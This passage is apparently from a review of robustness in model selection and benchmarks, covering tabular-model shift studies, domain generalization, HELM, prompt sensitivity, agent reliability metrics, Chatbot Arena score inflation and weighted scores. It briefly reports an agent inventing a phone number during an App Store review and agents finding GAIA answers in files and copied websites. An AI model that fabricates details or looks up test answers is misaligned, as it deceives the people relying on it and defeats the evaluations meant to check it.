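Cheng and colleagues tested models under distribution shift on nine datasets with up to 50,000 rows each. In one, models trained to predict income from Californian records were tested on records from Puerto Rico, which is mainly a concept shift. In another, the age mix of the population changed, which is mainly a covariate shift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Because the two kinds were tested on different datasets, other differences between the datasets may explain part of that gap. CatBoost had the best average rank over four measures (2.00), followed by XGBoost (2.25), while TabPFN v2, RealMLP and ModernNCA tied at 4.25.

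To test the effect of a changed objective, they scored the models on unshifted data from the same nine datasets with four measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the cases in the class of interest and raises few false alarms. On a diabetes dataset, the results depended heavily on the measure.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
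|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.876 | 0.817 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.510 | 0.044 |
| CatBoost | 0.874 | 0.817 | 0.557 | 0.210 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.239 |

The four models have almost equal accuracy, but the two most accurate find hardly any of the rarer class. A model that always predicted the more common class would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. But TabPFN v2 ranks people by risk almost as well as any of the others, with an AUC within 0.001 of the best. Its problem is probably the cut-off at which it predicts the rarer class, which a user could lower without changing models. A poor F1 score therefore isn't always a reason to reject a model.

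### How far the results support the advice

Cheng and colleagues recommend treating robustness as a critical criterion when comparing models, alongside performance in closed environments. The results for missing features are good evidence for this, because the models' ranking with all features was a poor guide to their ranking when some features were missing.

The results for distribution shift are weaker evidence that closed-environment scores mislead model choice. CatBoost was first or tied for first on unshifted accuracy in six of the nine datasets, and it also had the best average rank under shift. A developer who compared the models on closed-environment data from those datasets would usually have picked CatBoost, correctly. Relying instead on TabPFN v2's record on other benchmarks would have been a mistake.

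Table size may also explain some of TabPFN v2's deficit. Cheng and colleagues note that the model is limited to about 10,000 rows, but eight of the nine training sets were larger. On the ninth, which had 4,254 rows, it was the most accurate of the seven models on unshifted data. They therefore suggest TabPFN v2 for small datasets, covariate shift and classes of similar size, and tree-based models for most other tables in open environments.

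Their overall ranking only partly supports that last suggestion. Averaged over the four changes, the ranks were 3.37 for CatBoost, 3.49 for XGBoost, 3.53 for TabPFN v2, 3.82 for RealMLP and 3.93 for random forest. Cheng and colleagues name random forest as one of the models that consistently beat TabPFN v2, but it ranks below TabPFN v2 here. Even its 3.93 depends on a first place for missing features, which is hard to reconcile with their average scores, where random forest is never better than fourth once features are missing. TabPFN v2 would drop from third to fifth without the new-class test, where most scores were close to guessing.

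The ranks therefore support CatBoost more than tree-based models in general. They apply to only one version of TabPFN, so a later version would need its own tests.

### Choosing for conditions nobody has seen

A developer could look for what closed-environment scores miss by also scoring the candidate classifiers under changed conditions, but data from the conditions that matter often don't exist yet.

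*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this problem with image datasets that contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine training algorithms, and compared three rules for choosing among the results. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives the average accuracy on the hidden domains for ordinary training, which minimises the error over all the training images.

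| Selection rule | Assumption | Seven datasets (%) | Without Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on held-back images from the training domains | The new domain resembles them | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Best average score when each training domain in turn is left out | Old and new domains vary in the same way | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Best score on images from the hidden domain | Labelled images from it are available | 68.9 | 70.7 |

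The second rule comes closest to imitating a change nobody has seen, but it did worst. Most of its deficit comes from Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits whose relation to their labels differs between domains. The models it selected there got 34.2% right, while guessing between the two classes would get 50%. On the other six datasets, it was less than a point behind the first rule. The third rule did almost two points better than the first, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that the first is the right one.

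The third rule cannot be used in practice, because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unknown, but its results show what the other rules miss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an algorithm designed to rely only on cues that work in the same way in every training domain. On Colored MNIST, it reached 70.2% under the third rule, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Under the first rule, both got about 52%. IRM had produced better models, but they could not be identified using held-back images from the training domains.

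The choice of rule also affected the order of the algorithms. Over all seven datasets, IRM was one point behind ordinary training under the first rule and 0.3 points ahead under the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless its developers say how to choose its settings. They also want researchers to state when a result depended on access to the test domain. None of the other eight algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule, so differences in how researchers trained, tuned and selected their models may explain much of the apparent progress in earlier papers.

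Every rule replaces the missing data with an assumption. A buyer who expects snow but has results only for noise and fog must assume that models that perform well in noise and fog also perform well in snow, and cannot check this without pictures of snow.

### Labelling a few examples from the new conditions

A buyer who can wait for the first pictures of snow no longer needs the assumption, but somebody has to label the pictures. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) try to reduce that work with a method called Model Selector. It starts with a set of finished models and unlabelled examples from the place of use, and gives each model the same probability of being the best. It then picks the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and a person labels it. After each label, the method multiplies the probability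 of every model that answered correctly by 1 − ε and that of every other model by ε, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here ε is the assumed error rate of the best model. With ε = 0.1, each label multiplies the odds of a model that was right over one that was wrong by nine. Okanovic and colleagues found that a factor this large can make the method settle on a model too early, and that a larger ε often works better.

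They tested the method on more than 1,500 models and 16 datasets. In the most favorable cases, it needed 94% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model, and 72% fewer to find one within a percentage point of it.

The number of labels needed also depends on how close the candidates are. If a buyer labels noisy images at random and the models make their errors independently, the 14-point gap between A and B would reach twice its standard error after about 90 images, and the two-point gap between B and C after about 3,700. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which lowers both numbers, but close candidates still take many more labels to separate, and choosing the wrong one loses the least accuracy.

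This approach works only after the conditions have changed. It can help a hospital that has just installed a new scanner choose among several models, but not a developer who has to pick one before knowing where customers will use it.

### Combining several scores from the same source

Some researchers have tried to choose more robust models without data from changed conditions. Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho (2022) argue in *Have we been Naive to Select Machine Learning Models?* that when many models are compared on a single set of data, the best score is often partly due to errors in that set's labels. They expect a model that does about equally well on several sets to be more trustworthy, so they use TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis, to select on all the sets at once.

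TOPSIS treats each model as a point, with one axis for each criterion. It builds an ideal point from the best value on every axis and a worst point from the lowest values, then calculates

closeness = distance to worst / (distance to ideal + distance to worst)

The model with the highest closeness score ranks first. In the hypothetical comparison, the ideal point is 90% clean and 76% perturbed accuracy, and the worst point is 40% and 39%. With equal weights and no rescaling, B scores 0.93, C 0.85, A 0.77 and D 0. B ranks first because it is near the best value on both measures, although it doesn't have the highest accuracy on either.

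Farias and colleagues trained 5,600 small networks in each of 18 runs on 14 datasets. They applied TOPSIS to three scores, none of which was perturbed accuracy: the score on the training set, on the validation set used to decide when to stop training, and on a further held-out set. They then checked the chosen models on a separate test set.

| Selection method | Held-out accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap between sets (points) |
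|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score alone | 91.76 | 85.54 | 3.94 |
| TOPSIS on three scores | 91.50 | 85.42 | 3.84 |

The two methods did not differ significantly in test accuracy. TOPSIS reduced the gap between sets by 0.1 points, which was statistically significant but small. Some reduction was likely in any case, because TOPSIS favors models with high scores on two of the sets that the other method does not use.

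Both methods overestimated test accuracy by about six points. Part of this gap comes from choosing the highest score among 5,600 candidates, which favours those that scored well by chance. But the average candidate also did 3.3 points worse on the test set than on the held-out set, so the test set was probably harder and selection explains only about half of the gap.

Farias and colleagues interpret agreement between the sets as a sign of robustness. But all the sets come from the same source, so agreement can show at most that a model has not memorised the noise in one of them. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 would probably have scored equally well on any number of sets from ImageNet. TOPSIS can select for robustness only if at least one axis measures performance when conditions change.

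### Choosing a model for each input

Instead of keeping one model, a developer can keep several and decide which to use for each input. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, make this choice with a measure of how firmly a model holds its prediction. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives to its first choice and p₂ the probability of its second, the measure is

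r = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

A model that gives 0.6 to one class and 0.3 to the next has r = 0.5. If it gives 0.5 and 0.05 instead, r is 0.9, although the model is less sure of its first choice. Lassance and De Bock prove that r is the amount by which the model's probabilities could be wrong, on a particular scale, before the prediction changed. Unlike perturbed accuracy, r measures the robustness of a single prediction and doesn't require altering any inputs.

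The method combines the two models with the best validation accuracy. It uses the more accurate model's prediction unless the second model's r is larger by more than a threshold factor. One version, RS-D, sets the threshold to maximize the combination's validation accuracy. The other, RS-I, looks for the group of inputs on which the second model has its largest advantage.

Lassance and De Bock used 15 tabular datasets to compare both versions with choosing the model that did best on validation data. They repeated the test after giving 5% of the training and validation rows wrong labels, which makes those data differ from the test data.

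| Method | Datasets where it beat the single best model | Average gain (points) | The same with 5% wrong labels | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-D | 10 of 15 | −0.02 | 9 of 15 | +0.10 |
| RS-I | 11 of 15 | +0.03 | 12 of 15 | +0.04 |

The method wins on most datasets, but by very little. With correct labels, RS-D's largest gain was about half a point, and it lost 1.4 points on a dataset of spoken vowels, where one model was much better than the others. RS-I lost only 0.4 points there. With wrong labels, four older methods that also choose a model for each input beat the single best model on at most 7 of the 15 datasets, so the new measure improves on them.

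Wrong labels in the training data are also a limited test of an open environment. A new scanner or a new season changes the inputs themselves, and a model may then be both wrong and very confident. The measure, r, would favour those predictions. Lassance and De Bock warn that r can favour overconfident models, and they advise developers to correct the models' probabilities first. But developers usually make that correction, and set the threshold, with validation data from the original source, so neither step is certain to work after the inputs change.

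## Robustness in comparisons of language models and agents

People rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. They make typing errors, choose other words and ask for answers in other formats. A comparison that gives a language model only one wording of each question can't show how much these differences affect its performance.

### HELM's worst-case score

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues made robustness part of a general comparison of language models. Their benchmark, HELM, appeared in November 2022 and covered 30 models. They tried to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each of 16 core tests, and did so for 98 of the 112 combinations of test and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the core tests, and some prominent models had none in common.

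To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues altered the questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors or changing the capitalisation. They then gave the model its lowest score across the versions of each question. For tests with right and wrong answers, this is

robustness score = (1/|D|) · Σ min 1[f(x_v) = y], with the minimum over the versions v of each question x

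This is the formula for robust accuracy in adversarial testing, but applied to a short, fixed list of changes instead of a search for the most damaging one. Here too, the score can be well below the accuracy on any single version if the model fails on different questions in different versions.

More accurate models also tended to have higher worst-case scores. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that cannot answer a question will rarely answer a misspelled version of it. But the most accurate model on a test was not always the most robust. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the 530-billion-parameter model TNLG v2 was the third most accurate at 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% under the alterations.

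Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, has mostly dropped this measure from its later leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (2023) calls the original benchmark "quite heavyweight" and introduces a lighter one that focuses only on capabilities. *HELM Capabilities* (2025) tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and conversation, but has no robustness test. The centre's current documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, gives efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of measures beyond accuracy, though it lists a separate leaderboard for robustness in questions about tables.

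A general robustness column is unlikely to return. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford CRFM no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards. The old results are still public, but they cover models that few people would now choose.

### Wording, answer order and format

A benchmark's designers also make choices that have nothing to do with the user, such as how to word the instructions, where to put line breaks and how to order the answers. Three studies published in 2024 found that these choices can change models' scores or rankings. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*) changed only the formatting of prompts and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (*State of What Art?*)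 reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that both the scores and the relative performance of 20 models changed. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*) found that small changes to MMLU, such as reordering the answer options, moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking.

Such changes can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may give a different answer, for instance because it tends to favour whichever option comes first, or it may give the same answer in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise. Only the first is a change in the model's judgement. The ranking changes only if some models' scores fall more than others'.

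NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* reports this variation. One test runs each model with ten ordinary prompts that differ in wording, layout and the amount of explanation they request. A second moves the correct answer of every multiple-choice question to the same position, first to A, then to B and so on. A third changes the random seed for generating answers. The leaderboard lists each model's average, lowest and highest accuracy over all these runs.

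It also lists a consistency rate, the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer to a question, right or wrong, averaged over the questions. If eight of ten prompts lead to answer B and two to answer C, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so the rate for that question is 64%. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Consistency rate (%) |
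|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 55.2 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.1 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8 | 49.3 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 49.9 | 36.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3 | 32.3 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.6 | 31.5 | 47.7 | 51.4 |

Each model's accuracy varies by 14 to 20 points, while the top two averages are 1.5 points apart. But the six models rank in the same order by average, lowest and highest accuracy. The same is true on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the third dataset, AGIEval, which uses exam questions, Llama 3 70B has a higher average than Mistral Large (69.7% against 68.8%) but lower minimum and maximum scores.

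The large ranges are therefore most misleading when people compare scores from different set-ups. If Mistral Large's developers published its best result, 69.2%, and a tester measured Llama 3.1 70B with an average prompt, Mistral Large would appear to lead by 2.6 points. NVIDIA notes that developers often report accuracy from an optimised set-up. Testing every model with the same prompts removes this problem, and using several makes the result depend less on any one prompt.

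Ranking the models by consistency rate gives a different order. Llama 3 70B is the most consistent model on MMLU-Pro but almost eight points less accurate than the leader. It would suit someone who values repeatable answers, but a model can be consistent by repeating its mistakes, as with the agreement measures for images.

SCORE tested six models, all from 2024, so its results cannot show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. The best recent evidence on robustness comes from tests of agents.

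### How to measure an agent's reliability

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that only answers questions, because it takes many steps and depends on tools that may break. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests for refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

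They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats in the tools' data. After each task, the agent stated how confident it was that it had succeeded, and GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules. From these runs, they calculated twelve measures in four groups. The table shows the range of each across the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is the best possible score.

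| Group | Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Same types of action in every run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Same order of actions in every run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time in every run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
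| Robustness | Environment | Success when names and formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence on tasks it solves | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Overall quality of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
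| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency compares the five runs of each task. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, then

outcome consistency = average over the tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p̂ = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, for that task. Three successes give 0.04, while five successes or five failures give 1. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The first is easier to use safely, because its operator can find out which tasks not to give it. But an agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent, with a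 success rate of 16.7%, scores 0.80 largely for this reason.

Five runs are few for this measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0, but five runs will sometimes all turn out the same way by luck, which raises its expected score to 0.2. The formula has also changed since the preprint. The earlier version gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used that version, with fewer models, in *New Paper* and reported scores between 0.30 and 0.75, which are more alarming than the corrected results.

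All three robustness measures use the same formula:

robustness = min(success rate after the change / baseline success rate, 1)

If rewording the instructions reduces an agent's success rate from 80% to 68%, its prompt robustness is 0.85. This is the robustness ratio used for models A to D, capped at 1. It has the same weakness with poor performers. An agent that completes only 27.9% of tasks has an average robustness of 0.95, slightly higher than that of the agent with the best overall reliability. The cap also biases scores slightly downward, because an agent that rewording does not affect will by chance do slightly better in some tests and slightly worse in others, and the cap removes only the gains. This bias matters most on τ-bench, where one task is almost 4% of the total.

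### What the agents did well and badly

The agents handled broken tools better than reworded prompts. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, but only two did for prompt robustness. However, the faults were fairly simple. Rabanser and colleagues point out that their tests did not include changes such as a reorganised database or a new version of a service, so a score of 1 is not evidence that an agent would cope with those. Kraishan's agents detected explicit errors far more often than wrong values that looked plausible.

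Agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they performed them. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways of solving a task. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, and became harder to predict as the tasks got harder. Whether this variation matters depends on the job. A company that has to audit every refund needs a repeatable procedure, but a brainstorming tool is useless if it always gives the same ideas.

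Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. A customer-service agent might report 80% confidence on every request and be right 80% of the time. Its confidence would be accurate on average but would not help staff decide which requests to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with an 80.0% success rate, is close to this example, with a discrimination score of 0.54 when guessing would give 0.5.

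Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations concerned money, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The safety score combines how often violations occur with how bad they are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues exclude the safety score from overall reliability so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious harm. On the tracker, for example, the agent in second place breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, but still has a safety score of 0.97. Including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.86 to 0.89.

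### Newer models and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest models' gains in robustness to prompt wording as generally modest. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions were reworded, while on GAIA several lost a lot. This is probably because a booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same one. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

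Accuracy is also a poor guide to this kind of robustness. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between success rate and prompt robustness is about 0.12. For average robustness it is about 0.3, well below the 0.51 needed for statistical significance with so few agents. Rewording the tasks could therefore change the ranking. The fourth and fifth most accurate agents have success rates of 74.6% and 71.1%, and prompt robustness of 0.84 and 0.95. Multiplying each agent's success rate by its prompt robustness suggests that they would complete about 63% and 68% of reworded tasks, which would reverse their order. This is only an estimate, because the tracker combines two benchmarks and the cap may hide some gains.

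These results are for agents and may not carry over to multiple-choice tests. A small misunderstanding can grow over an agent's many steps, whereas a model answering an exam question gives only one answer. Comparing generations fairly would require running old and new models on the same reworded questions, as SCORE does for its six models from 2024.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

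How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the scale. Between the least and most accurate agents, the success rate rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85, but reliability starts much closer to its maximum. Reliability lags much less when each gain is measured relative to the room for improvement. The failure rate falls by about three quarters, and unreliability (one minus reliability) by about half.

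Reliability also follows accuracy more closely than the headline suggests. The tracker's rankings by reliability and accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.88. Predictability accounts for almost 80% of the difference in reliability between the least and most accurate agents. The Brier score is not fully independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.83 if it succeeded on 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it succeeded on 20%, even though it judged itself the same way in both cases.

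A single reliability score therefore repeats part of the accuracy ranking. The separate columns are more useful, and the robustness and consistency columns add more information than the predictability column. The individual results are also less certain than they look, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one program to run the agents on each benchmark and say that others could give qualitatively different results. They also had to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file the agents could open and on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

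Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and rewording would never reduce its success rate. But they think high-stakes autonomous work would require a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and the best agent in their study reached 80.0%. Two agents with an 80% success rate can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time and in how they react to a reworded request.

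### Choosing the best of many submissions

Developers can raise a model's score on a fixed test by preparing it for the questions. Chatbot Arena, a widely followed leaderboard for language models, has no fixed questions. Anyone can enter a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

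Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe how developers' choices could inflate their models' scores. They studied two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before publishing one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the release of Llama 4.

Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model makes the model look better than it is, because each score contains some luck. Suppose the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The higher of two scores will then be too high by 0.56σ on average. The average excess is about 1.5σ with 10 versions, 2σ with 27 and 2.2σ with 50.

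Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the better score. The margins of about 21 points correspond to a standard deviation of about 11, so choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 22.

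The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These gains would require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. The margins of error are far too small to explain that much variation, so the versions would have to differ in quality. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for models with more votes than the two copies had.

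If the versions do differ in quality, choosing the best one is partly legitimate. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A developer who published the higher-scoring version might be offering users a better model, or one that scored higher by luck. Votes cast after the choice can show which, because they are not affected by the luck that influenced it. If a model was chosen on 3,000 votes and then received 27,000 more, an initial excess of 11 points from luck would shrink to about one.

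Arena therefore planned to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule that would require the score of every submitted version to be published permanently. They also suggest limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

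Access to users' prompts may matter more for robustness than lucky scores do. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, through the votes involving their models. To measure the effect of such data, they trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena, but helped only to a limited extent on other tasks. A model could therefore rank higher on the leaderboard because it fits Arena users' requests better, without performing better elsewhere.

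Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model instead of people to judge the answers. The experiment shows that new prompts alone do not prevent developers from adapting to a test if the same kinds of people keep asking the same kinds of question. It does not prove that any company's ranking rose this way.

### Long tasks in real settings

A test is harder to prepare for if it takes place in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a few long tasks in real or similarly complicated settings and having people study what the agents do. Helpers may step in when an obstacle, such as a check that the user is human, is unrelated to the ability under test. Other teams have had agents run a small shop and build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a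 computer can run.

For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code and a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. According to its records, it also invented a phone number for the review process. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed this.

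Such a test is closer to real use than τ-bench or GAIA, but much worse for ranking. Kapoor and colleagues write that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", because one agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's. A single success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it will, since even an agent that succeeds 5% of the time may succeed on its first attempt.

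More runs would help, but they are expensive. A tester would need about 40 runs of each agent for the gap between an 80% and a 60% success rate to reach twice its standard error. The app test cost about $1,000, so 80 runs would cost about $80,000 for one task. Most of this could probably be avoided, since 97.5% of the money went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, and developing the app cost $25. Other tasks, such as the compiler project, which cost about $20,000, have no such easy saving.

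An open-world evaluation also has no unaltered baseline. Websites change between runs, and one agent may meet an obstacle that another does not. If an agent fails, the tester cannot calculate its robustness ratio, because there is no way to measure how much performance it lost to the obstacle. Human help makes the comparison even harder, because two testers may step in at different points.

These evaluations are more useful for finding out what to test. For example, to study the failure of the agent that lost track of its login details, testers could run a controlled experiment in which they store a password early in a long task, ask for it many steps later, and compare the success rate with that of a version in which the password is always visible. They could easily repeat this with every agent and include the result in a ranking.

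## Combining accuracy and robustness into one weighted score

Readers of a leaderboard with one column for accuracy and another for robustness have to work out for themselves which model is better overall. Organisers who want a single order can merge the columns into one score, in two steps. They put the measures on a common scale, since nobody can sensibly add a percentage to a number of milliseconds. Then they multiply each measure by a weight and add the results. For two measures, x₁ and x₂, the score is

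score = w₁ × x₁ / s₁ + w₂ × x₂ / s₂

The weights, w₁ and w₂, represent how much each measure matters. The scale units, s₁ and s₂, affect the ranking in the same way as the weights.

### How the scale acts as a weight

Suppose a tester weights clean accuracy and the robustness ratio equally and adds them without scaling. A gets 90.67 (90 + 0.67), B 86.86, C 80.95 and D 40.98. This ranking is the same as ranking by accuracy alone, because the ratio adds less than one point to any model's score. If the tester writes the ratios as percentages instead, C leads with 175, followed by B with 172, A with 157 and D with 137.5. The weights are equal both times, but multiplying the ratio by 100 has the same effect as giving it 100 times the weight.

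The order depends on the exchange rate, which is the amount of the second measure that makes up for one unit of the first:

exchange rate = (w₁ / s₁) / (w₂ / s₂)

One point of accuracy makes up for a drop of 1 in the ratio in the tester's first version, and a drop of 0.01 in the second. Two testers with the same exchange rate between accuracy and the ratio will always rank the models in the same order, whatever scales and weights they use. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning unless the scales are stated.

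### Min-max scaling and an added model

Min-max scaling is a common choice. It gives the worst model on each measure 0 and the best 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The table applies it to the hypothetical models with equal weights, first without D and then with D.

| Model | Accuracy, without D | Ratio, without D | Score, without D | Accuracy, with D | Ratio, with D | Score, with D |
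|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| D | – | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without D, B leads C by 0.64 to 0.50, but adding D to the table puts C ahead by 0.86 to 0.77, even though neither B nor C has changed. D's poor accuracy stretches the accuracy range from 10 points to 50, so each accuracy point adds a fifth as much to the score as before, while the range of the ratios hardly changes. One accuracy point now offsets only 0.6 ratio points, down from 2.8, so B's lead of six accuracy points no longer outweighs C's lead of nine ratio points. Anyone who wanted C to win could get this result by entering an inaccurate model like D.

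Standard scores have the same weakness if the tester recalculates them for each new set of models. A standard score, or z-score, is the number of standard deviations a model's result is above or below the average. Without D, the mean of the two standard scores is 0.23 for B and −0.12 for C, so B ranks higher. Adding D puts C ahead of B, 0.51 to 0.29.

Fixed limits prevent these reversals. If both scales always run from 0% to 100%, C beats B by 87.5 to 86.0 with or without D. But those limits make one accuracy point count as much as one ratio point, a choice nobody made deliberately. Response time and memory use have no natural upper limit, so someone would have to invent one.

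The table also shows a problem with using the ratio. D ties with A, although A gets more images right both with and without noise, and D would win by 0.60 to 0.40 if clean accuracy had 40% of the weight. One point of the ratio is 1% of a model's own clean accuracy, so it equals 0.9 points of perturbed accuracy for A and only 0.4 for D, but a weighted sum counts it the same for both. Combining clean accuracy with perturbed accuracy avoids this problem. Both are shares of correct answers, so they need no scaling, and a model that is better on both always gets the higher score.

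### How Dynaboard estimates an exchange rate

Ma and colleagues base the scale of their Dynascore on the marginal rate of substitution, which in economics is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for one more unit of another. Someone who would accept two gigabytes of extra memory use for one more point of accuracy has a rate of two gigabytes per point. Ma and colleagues had no data on what users would give up, so they estimated a default rate from the models on the leaderboard. They assumed that all the models are equally useful, so that a model with lower performance makes up for it on other measures.

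The calculation sorts the models by performance, P. For each pair of neighbours, it divides the difference in the other measure, M, by the difference in performance and ignores the sign. The average over all the pairs is the average marginal rate of substitution, or AMRS:

AMRS = average of |M₍ᵢ₎ − M₍ᵢ₊₁₎| / (P₍ᵢ₎ − P₍ᵢ₊₁₎)

Dividing M by its AMRS converts it into points of performance. The Dynascore is then a weighted sum:

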